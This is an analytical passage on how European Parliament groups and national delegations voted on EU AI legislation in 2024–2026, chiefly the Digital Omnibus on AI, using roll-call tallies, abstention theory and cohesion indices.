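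The Left has voted more consistently than its totals suggest. None of its members voted for the 2022 report or, in committee, for the 2023 mandate, and only four voted for the AI Act. The police exceptions cannot be the only reason, because the 2023 mandate did not contain them. The group later supported the convention and the copyright resolution, which sought stronger protection for authors. It seems to reject compromises it considers too weak and support texts that promise more protection, but this does not explain why 25 of its members backed the general resolution of 2021.

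### Does the centre coalition pass the four tests?

The centre coalition of the EPP, the Socialists and Renew does well on the first test, which is whether it recurs across files. The table gives group tallies for five plenary votes, on consumer policy, industrial strategy, product rules, copyright and a human rights treaty. Across the five, the coalition's members cast 1,876 votes, with 1,820 in favour and 17 against. The Greens joined them every time except in 2021, when 67 of the 73 Greens who voted abstained.

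The three groups' majority has also lasted through an election. They supplied 362 of the 618 votes cast on the AI Act in 2024 and 349 of the 630 cast on the convention in 2026. In all five votes they would have won even if every other member had voted against. Their margin has narrowed as they have lost seats.

The third test is whether the groups stay together when one of them has another majority available. Before 2024 the EPP had no right-wing majority without Renew, so its loyalty on AI proved little. In the present Parliament it has one. The EPP used it on 26 March 2026, in the same sitting as the Omnibus votes, when it joined the ECR, the Patriots and Sovereign Nations to open negotiations on returning migrants, against most of the Socialists.

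The EPP voted with the centre on AI that day. The ECR, the Patriots and Sovereign Nations backed an amendment to delete a change to Article 75 of the AI Act, which covers the supervision of systems built on general-purpose models. The amendment failed by 195 votes to 443, with 164 EPP members voting against and one in favour. If those 164 members had voted in favour, it would have passed by 359 to 279. This is the most direct evidence in this record that the EPP chose the centre on AI when it could have won with the right. The other amendments that the nationalist groups supported failed in much the same way.

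The evidence is weaker than it looks because the EPP had helped to write the text that the nationalists wanted to change, and its own Arba Kokalari was one of the two rapporteurs. A group has little reason to overturn its own compromise. A file where the compromise had broken down would be a harder test. This happened with the sustainability rules in 2025, when the chamber rejected the committee's compromise and the EPP then passed its version with votes from the right.

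Results on the fourth test, unity on amendments, are mixed. In 2023 the EPP broke with the Socialists and Renew over police use of live facial recognition, and lost. In 2026 the coalition held, and majorities of the EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the Greens voted the same way in each of the first 26 roll calls on the Digital Omnibus. On economic laws in the previous Parliament, the centre often split over amendments.

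The three groups that backed the AI Act by 362 votes to 3 also supported the Omnibus, which postponed parts of it. Kokalari, who steered the Omnibus, had been one of seven committee members to vote against the mandate for the Act in May 2023, three years earlier. Without the Omnibus, the duties for listed high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. Someone who correctly predicted in 2024 that these groups would keep voting together on AI could still have been wrong about what they would vote for.

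### Do large majorities hide the conflict?

One objection is that a majority of 500 measures how well the groups bargained beforehand, and that they disagreed earlier, in meetings where nobody records names. There is good evidence for this. The plenary adopted the 2023 mandate as it came out of committee, so the groups had made any trades before June. In *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, Greens/EFA called the bans that the committees had added "a big win for our group" and judged the compromise a reasonable balance between regulation and incentives for innovation, which suggests that the group had accepted some things it did not want.

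The timetable also encouraged the groups to settle in 2026. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, the Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament followed on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The postponement would have been useless unless it became law before 2 August. Blocking the text would have kept the old dates, which the EPP and Renew did not want, and sacrificed the ban on sexual image apps, which had wide support.

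On 18 March 2026 the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees approved the mandate by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. That is 86% in favour, compared with 89% in the plenary eight days later. The result looks like strong support for the coalition, but the committees were also voting on a finished text. Their vote confirms that the groups had a deal by 18 March but doesn't show what they had given up to reach it.

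Amendment votes are more useful because members have to decide on a single point. The European Parliament's list of votes for 26 March shows who opposed the centre in each of the first 26 votes on the Omnibus.

| Amendments | For–against–abstentions | Position of the centre groups and Greens | Main opponents of that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen that the nationalist groups supported | 162 to 220 for, 406 to 443 against | Against | ECR, Patriots, Sovereign Nations |
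| 87, second part | 112–479–38 | Against | Patriots, Sovereign Nations |
| 11 | 471–161–2 | For | ECR, Patriots |
| 36 | 444–176–12 | For | ECR, Patriots, Sovereign Nations |
| 60, fourth part | 464–161–13 | For | ECR, Patriots, Sovereign Nations |
| 31 and 32 | 544–75–20 and 518–97–7 | For | Sovereign Nations, most of the ECR |
| 81 and 82 | 548–74–13 and 541–81–15 | For | The Left |
| 103, 105 and 106 | 90–522–16, 76–542–15 and 67–540–33 | Against | The Left |

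The table shows no conflict between the EPP and the Socialists over these points that the large final majority might have hidden. The closest of the fifteen nationalist amendments failed by 186 votes, and at most 23 EPP members, most of them Polish, voted for any one of them. The conflict in the table is between the centre and the groups outside the deal, and the right did not always vote together. Sovereign Nations backed amendment 11 against the ECR and the Patriots, and most of the ECR voted with the centre on the second part of amendment 87.

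This answers the objection only in part, because the sample is likely to be one-sided. Groups outside a deal have the most to gain from public votes on their own amendments, while those inside it have usually agreed not to reopen it. Roll calls would therefore be rare on issues where the EPP and the Socialists had already compromised, even if they had fought over them for weeks. The unity in the table is partly a result of such deals and does not prove that the groups never disagreed.

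A few votes show which parts of the bargain some members disliked. Amendments 81 and 82 were part of the committee's package, and members asked to vote on them separately. Most nationalists supported them, but The Left opposed them, as did 12 members of Renew, 12 or 13 Greens, and nine or ten Socialists, mostly Germans. Amendment 106 would have deleted the extra time that the Omnibus gave providers to watermark AI-generated content. Its supporters included 11 Renew members and seven Socialists, all elected in France, and 13 Greens. These rebellions were small, and none came close to changing a result. They did not follow group lines, which suggests that some of the remaining disagreement within the centre was between national parties.

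The final text contains further signs of a trade. The EPP and Renew obtained later dates, help for mid-sized companies and lighter duties for products under other safety laws. The groups to their left obtained the ban on sexual image apps and kept the duty to register systems under Article 6(4). It is hard to know how much each side wanted these things at the start, and some clauses that look like concessions may have been popular with all the groups. But the mixture looks more like a bargain than a shared view of how strictly to regulate AI.

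Given this objection, a majority of 569 is weak evidence of how much the groups agree on AI policy. It does show that the EPP, the Socialists and Renew could still reach a bargain on AI in 2026 and defend it against amendments from both sides, whereas their compromise on sustainability had collapsed a few months earlier. Bargains also differ in how much support they keep outside the groups that wrote them. On 2 June the two committees approved the agreement with the Council by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). When the whole chamber voted two weeks later, 174 members abstained.

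## What abstentions conceal

In June 2026, three times as many members abstained on the Digital Omnibus on AI as voted against it. The three nationalist groups accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. In March, 182 of the 184 nationalists who took part had voted for the mandate, so either the text had become worse for them by June or they wanted something a yes vote could not give them. Abstentions are harder to interpret than votes for or against, because members with opposite views can abstain on the same text.

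### Why members abstain

Some members abstain because they don't care about a file or because they know too little about it to choose. Theorists describe a related case, the swing voter's curse, in which a poorly informed member does better to leave a close vote to colleagues who know more, since casting the deciding vote may well produce the wrong result. Such abstentions should be few and scattered across the groups.

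Other MEPs abstain because their national party wants one thing and their European group another. Abstaining offends each less than voting against it would. These abstentions tend to cluster by country, while the rest of the group votes for or against.

A protest abstention withholds support from a text but lets it pass. A group uses it when it dislikes a law but dislikes the alternative more. Nearly the whole group then abstains, usually after explaining its reasons in public and when the result is not in doubt.

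Members may also abstain to change the result. A group that could defeat a text may abstain in exchange for a concession, or to let the text pass without being blamed for it. This works only if enough members abstain to change the result, and how many that takes depends on the margin and the voting rule.

### When an abstention counts

Under a majority of votes cast, a text passes if more members vote for it than against it. Abstentions don't count as votes cast, so every two of them lower the number of votes needed by one. In June, 654 members took part. If all of them had voted for or against, the law would have needed 328 votes, but the 174 abstentions reduced that to 241.

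A member who abstains instead of voting against a text raises its margin, the votes for minus the votes against, by one. Abstainers could have defeated a text only if there were at least as many of them as the margin. On 11 March, the clause limiting message scanning to suspects passed by 32 votes with 174 abstentions, so the abstainers could easily have defeated it. In June the margin was 366 votes.

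When the treaties require a majority of all members, the number of votes needed is the same however many members vote, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against. In the July vote on stopping the scanning rules, an opponent of scanning who abstained helped the rules as much as a member who voted to keep them.

The Digital Omnibus needed only a majority of votes cast because Parliament adopted the June text as its first-reading position, replacing the amendments of 26 March (European Parliament, 2026).

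### What research has found

Noury (2004) tested several theories of abstention on European Parliament roll calls from 1989 to 1999 and found that members abstained significantly less when a vote was close. This pattern is hard to reconcile with pure indifference, since a member who did not care about a text would have little reason to care about the margin.

Members can also avoid a choice less conspicuously than by abstaining, by signing in for the sitting but not voting. *Competing Principals and Non-Vote Decisions in the European Parliament* (Font, 2020) studied this behavior in the final votes on 395 laws adopted between 2009 and 2014. Members did this in 7.1% of cases, twice as often as they abstained. The probability was 4% when a member's national party and European group agreed, and 21% when they disagreed.

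The size of that gap depended on how lopsided the vote was. Font measured closeness as

c = 1 − (F − A) / (F + A)

which is 0 when nobody votes against and approaches 1 as the two sides become equal. In the most lopsided votes, members whose party and group disagreed sat out with a probability of 34%, compared with 5% for the others. In the closest votes, both figures fell to about 3%. Members caught between two loyalties avoid choosing when their vote would not matter, and choose when it might.

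Font then counted abstentions together with silent attendance. The results were broadly the same, and disagreement between party and group had an even larger effect. An earlier study by Monika Mühlböck and Nikoleta Yordanova also found that members abstain when their loyalties to party and group conflict.

Some groups abstain far more than others, and divided loyalties do not fully explain the difference. In Font's data, EPP members abstained in 0.45% of cases, Socialists in 1.2%, the ECR in 10% and the radical left in 19.7%. Even after Font accounted for disagreements between party and group, the ECR and the radical left were more likely than the Greens to abstain or sit out. Those groups are more often outside the compromise, and abstaining as a bloc is one way to show it.

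The June vote scores 0.24 on Font's scale, so it was lopsided enough for members to abstain with little consequence. A mapping program that drops abstentions would treat the ECR as unanimous supporters, because it cast 13 votes for the law and none against. The program would omit Sovereign Nations from the vote, because all its members abstained.

### The vote of 16 June 2026

The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The June figures come from HowTheyVote.eu, and the March figures are counts of names in the European Parliament's roll-call list.

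| Group | Mandate, 26 March | Final law, 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167–0–0 | 167–0–1 |
| Socialists | 101–2–3 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew | 57–0–12 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens | 38–7–3 | 35–2–9 |
| The Left | 9–25–3 | 8–31–2 |
| ECR | 74–0–0 | 13–0–62 |
| Patriots | 83–0–0 | 20–6–51 |
| Sovereign Nations | 25–0–2 | 0–0–22 |
| Non-attached | 15–11–0 | 9–14–5 |
| Total | 569–45–23 | 423–57–174 |

The law won 146 fewer votes than the mandate because support from the nationalist groups fell from 182 votes to 33. Support from everyone else rose from 387 to 390.

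Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the groups gave opposite reasons for disliking the text. In the debate on 15 June, the Polish member Piotr Müller said that the ECR would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Renew, the Patriots and Sovereign Nations also thought that the simplification fell short. The Greens and The Left thought that there had been no need to reopen the AI Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", although they welcomed the ban on apps that make sexual images without consent.

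These complaints predict the votes poorly. Renew and the Patriots agreed that the law was too timid, but 84% of Renew's voting members supported it, compared with 26% of the Patriots'. The Greens and The Left agreed that the Act should have been left alone, but the Greens voted 35 to 2 for the law and The Left voted 31 to 8 against it. Whether a group was part of the compromise predicts its vote better. Renew had supplied one of the two rapporteurs, and the Greens had voted with the centre on most of the disputed amendments in March.

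Before the final vote, the Patriots tabled a motion to reject the agreement with the Council. It failed by 135 votes to 468, with 51 abstentions. The Patriots have 85 members, so at least 50 of the 135 votes came from outside the group. They may have come from other nationalists who wanted a looser law, members of The Left who wanted to keep the old one, or both.

Only 57 members then voted against the law itself. At least 78 of those who had wanted to reject the agreement must therefore have abstained, voted for the law or taken no part in the final vote. The Patriots, who had proposed the rejection, cast six votes against it.

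### Were the abstentions strategic?

The abstainers could not have stopped the law. If all 174 had voted against, it would have passed by 423 to 231. If the 33 nationalists who supported it had also voted against, it would still have passed by 390 to 264. The law also cleared the higher threshold of a majority of all members, with more than 60 votes to spare. The result was foreseeable, since the two committees had approved the agreement two weeks earlier with only four votes against.

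The abstainers could not change the wording either. Negotiators had closed the deal on 7 May, more than five weeks before Müller spoke. Pisonero Hernàndez's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* describes amendments the ECR had tabled for the plenary. One would have specified that the AI Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system goes on the market. Another would have tied the "high-risk" label to a genuine safety function.

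Members never voted on the ECR's amendments, because adopting the compromise first made them irrelevant. The same had happened with the anti-corruption law in March. According to the European Parliament's list of results, members refused by 446 votes to 179 to take up the amendments to that law, and five from the ECR lapsed once the agreement passed.

So protest is the better explanation for the abstentions, which were not an attempt to change this law. The ECR had reasons both to let the law pass and to withhold its support. The ECR Group's *Nudifier ban adopted, but AI Omnibus falls short on simplification* calls the package too cautious and objects that it could give the Commission more power. But it welcomes the ban on sexual image apps and quotes Assita Kanko, a Belgian ECR member, calling it "a giant step for women". Kanko also thought the longer deadlines were better than nothing.

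If the Omnibus had been voted down, the ECR would have lost both the ban and the delay, with the AI Act's original deadline less than seven weeks away. For a group that wants fewer duties, that was worse than an Omnibus it considered weak. By abstaining, the ECR got the delay without opposing the ban, and could still criticise the law as timid. It could do this safely because the centre groups had enough votes to pass the law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June, which completed the law's adoption.

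The same reasoning explains why The Left voted against. It preferred the AI Act as it stood, so the new ban was its only reason to help the Omnibus pass. This reasoning explains the Patriots' behaviour less well. They wanted less regulation, but their motion would have put the delay at risk. Since the motion had no chance of passing, it was probably a demonstration, and the group's 51 abstentions a few minutes later suggest that most of its members did not want the law to fail.

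The Parliament is also working on a second digital omnibus proposal, on data use and data protection. The nationalists may have abstained in June to show the EPP that it would have to make concessions to win their support on that file. After the March vote, the ECR Group accused the EPP and Renew, in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, of talking about competitiveness but voting against it. Müller promised to keep pushing both groups, as the ECR had done on migration. Nothing in the June vote confirms that the abstentions were strategic, and the EPP did not need the nationalists' votes then.

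### What changed after March

The ECR supported the mandate "with clear reservations" on 26 March, then abstained in June with similar reservations. When the committees approved the mandate on 18 March, the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns Europe still needs a competitiveness push* quoted Müller as calling it a step forward, "but only a partial one".

The mandate and the final law were also close. Both set the same new dates for high-risk systems and banned the sexual image apps. The final law was slightly looser on watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that software can recognise it). According to the trade body European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* (2026), the mandate gave companies until 2 November 2026 to comply, while the final law gave them until 2 December for systems already on the market.

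The rules for products changed more. The mandate had allowed lighter duties for a range of goods that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and toys. According to the European Parliament's press release, the final law exempts only machinery from the overlapping requirements. Michael McNamara, Renew's co-rapporteur, called this "a limited change". A narrower definition of "safety component" partly made up for the loss of the lighter duties, because an AI function that only assists the user no longer makes a product high-risk if its failure would endanger nobody. This partly met the ECR's demand about genuine safety functions, but the group wanted more on this in the Act itself.

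The talks with the Council removed some of the relief that the nationalist groups had voted for in March. That is a plausible reason for them to withdraw support, though a modest one for a shift of 149 votes.

The other explanation is that the two votes involved different commitments. A group that backs a mandate commits itself to little, and later talks may still improve the text, but a group that backs the final law shares responsibility for it. However, the ECR supported the Digital Services Act more strongly in the final vote than at the mandate stage, and its support for the Digital Markets Act barely changed, so the final stage alone cannot explain the fall in 2026. The most likely cause is a combination of the two, with the nationalists hoping that negotiators would loosen the text further, getting less than they started with, and having no later stage at which to try again.

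In Renew, by contrast, 12 members abstained in March and 11 in June, so neither the negotiations nor the type of vote made much difference to them. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained in June, and French members across all groups cast 57 of the 174 abstentions.

### Who wanted a looser law and who a stricter one

The ECR's 62 abstainers almost certainly wanted a looser law. The group said so before and after the vote, and had acted on that view in March by forcing recorded votes on 13 of its own amendments. All 13 failed, with 162 to 220 votes in favour.

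The 51 Patriots probably also wanted lighter duties for companies, but with conditions. In March they proposed simpler ways for small and medium-sized firms to comply with several of the Act's requirements. The amendment's second part, which would have limited this to AI trained on computers in the EU, won only 112 votes because most of the ECR joined the centre against it. The Patriots also tried to add a point to Article 5, which lists the uses of AI that the Act bans. The chamber rejected this by show of hands, so there is no record of how each member voted. Some Patriots might therefore refuse to back a looser law if it favoured American companies, and might back a stricter one if it banned something they dislike.

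The 22 members of Sovereign Nations are harder to classify. They said the simplification did not go far enough, but six of the nine amendments they tabled in March concerned a new article that lets companies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. They may have wanted to protect privacy, or to discourage companies from correcting for bias at all. They lean towards looser duties for companies but could vote for tighter limits on data.

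The nine Greens, two members of The Left and 11 Socialists who abstained probably wanted a stricter law. The Greens and The Left objected to reopening the Act. The best evidence about the Socialists comes from their French members. In March, seven of them voted to delete the extra time for watermarking. Three French Socialists, possibly among those seven, later filed corrections saying that they had meant to abstain on the mandate as a whole.

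Renew's 11 abstentions are a reason not to rely on what a group says in debate. Renew complained of too little simplification, but 11 of its French members had supported the same amendment on watermarking, which would have made the Omnibus stricter. If the June abstainers were largely the same people, they disagreed with their group's complaint. The other abstainers were one EPP member and five non-attached members, and any explanation of their votes would be a guess.

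On this reading, about 135 of the 174 abstainers leaned towards a looser law and about 22 towards a stricter one, while the leanings of the rest are uncertain. The direction of these leanings is more reliable than their strength, because a group whose amendments are bound to fail can ask for more than it needs, and members who followed the group's line may not all share its spokesperson's reasons.

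The EPP's 167 votes for the law, the nationalists' 33 and their 135 abstentions add up to 335, eight more than half of the 654 members who took part. If the EPP had wanted a looser Omnibus and the nationalist groups had agreed on a text, it could have passed that day without any Socialist or Renew votes. The Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left had only 284 members present, so a stricter Omnibus would have needed at least 44 votes from other groups.

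## European group or national party

In the June 2026 vote on the Digital Omnibus on AI, most members of the ECR and Sovereign Nations groups abstained, including members from several countries. The French members who abstained came from rival groups and mainly had in common the country that elected them. To forecast a vote, it helps to know whether members usually vote with their group or with others from their country.

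### Measuring how united a group is

Cohesion is the degree to which the members of a group or a delegation vote alike. The standard measure for the European Parliament is the agreement index of Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland, which lies behind the averages of about 0.78 in their study of roll-call bias. If T members take part and M of them choose the most popular of the three options, the index is

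A = [M − ½(T − M)] ÷ T

T includes abstentions, unlike the Parliament's own count of votes cast. In June, 13 ECR members voted for the law, none voted against and 62 abstained. Subtracting half of 13 from 62 leaves 55.5, and dividing that by 75 gives a score of 0.74. A group that splits evenly between the three options scores 0, because half of the other two thirds equals the largest third. An even split between only two options scores 0.25, so a low positive score can mean that a group split in half.

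The table shows the index for five votes on AI. The March 2026 figures for the Omnibus come from the European Parliament's roll-call list, and the rest come from the group totals on HowTheyVote.eu.

| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Copyright and AI, 10 March 2026 | AI convention, 11 March 2026 | Omnibus mandate, 26 March 2026 | Omnibus final, 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
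| Socialists | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Renew | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Greens | 0.86 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| The Left | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| ECR | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Identity and Democracy | 0.66 | – | – | – | – |
| Patriots | – | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Sovereign Nations | – | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The EPP is the steadiest group. The Socialists were almost unanimous on the AI Act but noticeably less so on the law that postponed parts of it. The ECR went from 0.18 to 1.00 in sixteen days, so an average for that group would be of little use in predicting its next vote.

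A group can score high without taking a side. Sovereign Nations scored 1.00 in June because all 22 of its members who took part abstained. The older Rice index, which divides the gap between votes for and against by their sum, can overstate unity because it ignores abstentions. It would give the ECR 1.00 in June.

The agreement index also leaves out members who took no part, 64 of them in June. Font found that members whose national party and European group disagree are much more likely to miss a vote, so the index probably makes groups look more united than they are. The index also doesn't show which way a group votes. Most of the ECR moved together from support in March to abstention in June, and a forecaster can easily get such a shift wrong even when the group stays united.

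### Countries

The same formula works for the members a country elects. The second column lists votes for, votes against and abstentions on 16 June 2026, using data from HowTheyVote.eu.

| Country | Omnibus final | Index, Omnibus final | Index, AI Act 2024 | Index, copyright and AI 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 66–11–13 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| France | 7–9–57 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Italy | 36–4–32 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
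| Spain | 41–5–10 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Poland | 27–1–19 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Romania | 20–0–7 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Netherlands | 20–6–3 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Belgium | 14–3–4 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Sweden | 19–2–0 | 0.86 | – | 0.45 |
| Czechia | 17–0–2 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

These scores do not measure national feeling. An invented country that elects 20 EPP members and 20 ECR members, all of whom always follow their group, would score 1 on 26 March, when both groups supported the Omnibus mandate. It would score 0.25 on 16 June, when the EPP voted for the law and the ECR abstained, even though nothing had happened in the country between the two votes.

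Italy's 0.25 looks like a case of this. Brothers of Italy, the largest Italian party in the ECR, won 24 seats in 2024, and the League, which sits with the Patriots, won eight. Their combined 32 seats match the number of Italians who abstained. In Poland, the parties of the governing coalition won 27 seats, nearly all of them now in the EPP, the Socialists and Renew, and 27 Poles voted in favour. Matching totals don't prove that the same people cast the votes, but neither country's result needs a national explanation.

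Guessing that each member would do what most of their group did would have been right for 539 of the 626 group members who took part in June, or 86%. Guessing the same way by country, for the ten countries in the table, would have been right for 317 of 455 members, or 70%. Guessing that all 455 would vote in favour would have got 267 right. The gain of 50 from knowing the country comes entirely from France, the only one of the ten where most members did not support the law.

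The totals show that two national parties broke with their groups. All 21 Swedish members voted and none abstained. No ECR member voted against the law, so the Sweden Democrats, who sit with the ECR, must all have voted in favour while most of their group abstained. Czechia recorded two abstentions, two absences and no votes against. The Czech party ANO, which belongs to the Patriots, won seven seats, so at least three of its members, and probably more, voted for the law while most Patriots abstained.

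### What changed in France

In March 2024, 65 of the 73 French members who took part voted for the AI Act. In June 2026, seven of the 73 who took part voted for the Omnibus.

The 2024 election explains little of that fall of 58, because the parties that gained the most seats in France had supported the Act. The Rassemblement National went from 23 seats at the 2019 election, counting those France received after Brexit, to 30, and the Socialists and their allies went from 6 to 13. Only one French member abstained on the Act, and seven voted against it.

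The parties whose gains could have reduced French support added fewer seats. France Insoumise, which sits with The Left, rose from six seats to nine, and Reconquête, a nationalist party founded after the 2019 election, won five. Even if all eight additional members had withheld their support, they would account for only eight of the 58 lost votes. The other 50 or so must come from parties that voted for one text and not for the other.

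That need not mean they changed their minds, because the AI Act created duties and the Omnibus postponed some of them. Abir Al-Sahlani, a Swedish member of Renew, voted against the Act in 2024 and for the Omnibus in 2026, as one would expect from someone who had always found the rules too heavy. French members of Renew seem to have moved in the opposite direction. Almost all of them had backed the Act, and 11 were already voting for stricter watermarking rules in March 2026. Grégory Allione, one of the newcomers, abstained in June.

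The Rassemblement National changed its position between the two votes. On 26 March, every member of its European group, the Patriots, who took part supported the mandate. Twelve weeks later, with the same seats and a similar text, most French nationalists abstained. If the French parties still held the seats they won in 2024, at most 30 of the 57 French abstentions can have come from outside the Rassemblement National and Reconquête: 11 from Renew, 11 from the Socialists, five from the Greens, two from The Left and one from the EPP. At least 27 therefore came from those two parties.

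The two nationalist parties won 35 seats. Even if all 35 members abstained, at least 14 of the abstentions must have come from French members of Renew and the Socialists, who have 26 seats between them. This supports Szczepanski's report for the French outlet Électron libre that the French Renew and Socialist delegations largely abstained.

The same report also says that the French Socialists voted against the text in the decisive vote on the agreement with the Council. They cannot have done so as a bloc, because the official result shows only four Socialists from all 27 countries voting against it. Nine French members voted against, and all nine could have come from France Insoumise, whose group mostly opposed the law.

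The report may refer to the Patriots' failed motion to reject the agreement, which won 135 votes according to Pisonero Hernández. Even if all 77 Patriots and all 41 members of The Left who took part in the final vote had supported the motion, at least 17 votes must have come from elsewhere, and some could have been from French Socialists. Most likely, the French Socialists backed the motion and then mostly abstained on the law after it failed. Sovereign Nations or ECR members could also have supplied those votes, so only the list of names for the motion would settle the question. If the French Socialists did back it, they voted with the Patriots to stop a law that they found too loose and that the Patriots thought did not go far enough.

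The French members account for most of the division in their groups. If the 11 Renew abstainers were all French, Renew's index without them rises from 0.76 to 1.00. If the 11 Socialist abstainers were also all French, the Socialists' index without them rises from 0.83 to 0.95.

### The ECR's split on copyright

On 10 March 2026, the ECR cast 33 votes for the resolution on copyright and generative AI and 25 against, with 15 abstentions. Its index of 0.18 is the lowest in the table of groups. The country totals on HowTheyVote.eu show roughly where the group split.

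Of Italy's 76 members, 64 voted in favour, one voted against, seven abstained and four did not take part. The League must account for most of the 12 who did not vote in favour, because only one Patriot from any country supported the resolution. No more than about five of the 12 could have belonged to Brothers of Italy, so about 19 or more of that party's 24 members voted in favour. They cast most of the ECR's 33 votes for the resolution.

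Polish members voted 21 to 20 for the resolution, with three abstentions. Law and Justice, the other big party in the ECR, won 20 seats in 2024 and probably supplied most of the Polish votes against. Without its votes, almost all of the 13 votes against from the EPP, the Socialists and Renew would have to have been Polish. The Greek member Galato Alexandraki, of the nationalist party Greek Solution, was one of the 15 who abstained.

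The ECR's two largest parties took opposite sides on whether Europe needs an extra legal framework for licensing protected works to AI companies. Brothers of Italy, which leads Italy's government, voted with the opposition Democratic Party, the largest Italian party among the Socialists. Polish parties seem to have split between government and opposition. The ECR had no agreed view on the resolution, which was not binding, so it lost little by letting each party vote as it chose.

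Sixteen days later the two parties voted together for the Omnibus mandate. The group agrees on lighter duties for companies but divides over who should be paid for the material that AI companies use. Italian conservatives may see a need to protect authors, while Polish conservatives may see another European rule.

### When national parties defect

Members have good reasons to follow their European group. They vote on far more texts than anyone could study, so they rely on group colleagues who sat on the responsible committee. Group leaders also influence who gets committee posts and reports. But a member's national party decides who stands for election and where they appear on the list, and it can insist on its own position when a vote matters to it.

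*Fractionalized but ambitious?* (Buzogány and Ćetković 2021) reviews the research on when members follow their national party rather than their European group. Heike Klüver and Jae-Jae Spoon found that national parties press their members harder on issues that matter to them at home. Rory Costello and Robert Thomson found that members side with their government on very salient laws, especially if their own party is in office. On most texts, no national party has a strong view, so none challenges the group's instructions.

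Buzogány and Ćetković then tested these ideas on the final votes on twelve climate and energy laws between 2014 and 2019, using the agreement index. Overall, the EPP, the Socialists, the liberals and the Greens all scored above 0.9. They had expected the two largest groups to be more united in close votes, but found the reverse. The Socialists scored lowest, below 0.8, on the law with the narrowest majority.

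Members from parties with ministers in the Council supported the climate laws more often. In Poland, Czechia, Austria and Hungary, over half of the opposition parties' members joined their government in rejecting climate laws that it opposed. These were real national blocs, unlike the apparent one in the invented country above. Such blocs were rare, and the expected gap between eastern and western members was mostly due to Polish members.

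The regressions count an abstention as a vote against, which weakens their results because the two have different effects under a simple majority. A party that abstains to avoid a quarrel with its group is therefore counted as an opponent of the law. The agreement index treats abstentions separately, so its results do not have this problem.

Edoardo Bressanelli, Christel Koop and Christine Reh studied whether deals struck in trilogue make groups more united, a question closer to AI law. In a summary of their work, Papakostas and colleagues report that the three centre groups voted more cohesively on such early agreements than on other legislation between 1999 and 2011. The Omnibus fits this pattern poorly, since Renew's index barely moved between the mandate and the agreed text and the Socialists' fell by 0.10. A trilogue can commit the negotiating groups to a deal that one national delegation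 still does not support, particularly when the Council has removed something that delegation wanted.

Papakostas and colleagues also measured how far each national party strayed from its group in the first year of the present Parliament. The Socialists were the most cohesive group, followed closely by the EPP and Renew, while the ECR and the Patriots were the least cohesive. On technology, the Austrian Freedom Party stood out among the Patriots, as did Reconquête within Sovereign Nations. This evidence is thin because the study included only ten votes on technology. Reconquête also had only one member in Sovereign Nations, Sarah Knafo, and the other groups had rewritten her draft on technological sovereignty.

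Any measure of this kind is hard to interpret for large parties, because it compares a party with its group's average and a large party makes up much of that average. Papakostas and colleagues call Sovereign Nations in practice a single-party group built around Alternative for Germany. The Rassemblement National has over a third of the Patriots' seats. When it abstains, abstention is likely to be the group's position, and a small party that votes in favour counts as deviating. It makes little sense to ask whether the Rassemblement National follows its group or its national leadership, because the two would usually take the same position.

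Parties whose members sit in different groups offer a cleaner test of whether the European group or the national party matters more. The Estonian Centre Party has two members, one in the ECR and the other in Renew. Papakostas and colleagues found that members in this position still vote alike, because their national party's priorities outweigh the group's. Two members are too few to settle the general question, but they are an exception to the rule that group predicts votes better than country.

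When a European group splits, it tends to split along national party lines. EU Matrix's analysis of the March 2026 session has several examples. The 37 Socialists who broke with their group to support a legally enforceable right to housing included nearly all the Spanish and French Socialists and all the Croatian ones. On a call for access to free, safe and legal abortion, the EPP cast 73 votes for and 53 against, with 32 abstentions. Most of its German and Austrian members voted against, while most of the Spanish abstained. Among the Patriots, ANO and Spain's Vox voted for the clause limiting message scanning to suspects, while Hungary's Fidesz and the Austrian Freedom Party voted against it.

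These cases suggest counting national party delegations before individual members. For this purpose, the group of 136 Socialists is 27 parties, a handful of which are large enough to matter. Across Parliament, ten national parties hold 204 seats, according to Papakostas and colleagues, while 83 have one member each.

### Delegations worth watching

On AI, national party matters least in the EPP. The group's cohesion score has been between 0.89 and 1.00 on all five votes, despite its deep divisions over abortion and pay. Its Polish members are a partial exception, as they cast most of the few EPP votes for nationalist amendments to the Omnibus.

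The 26 French members of Renew and the Socialists matter more, because without them the centre coalition would fall from 397 seats to 371. They are likely to withhold support when a digital law loosens duties or weakens rules on copyright and content labelling, and to rejoin the coalition when a law tightens them. They are therefore most useful to opponents of a deregulating compromise, who would need only 12 more defections to bring the centre below 360.

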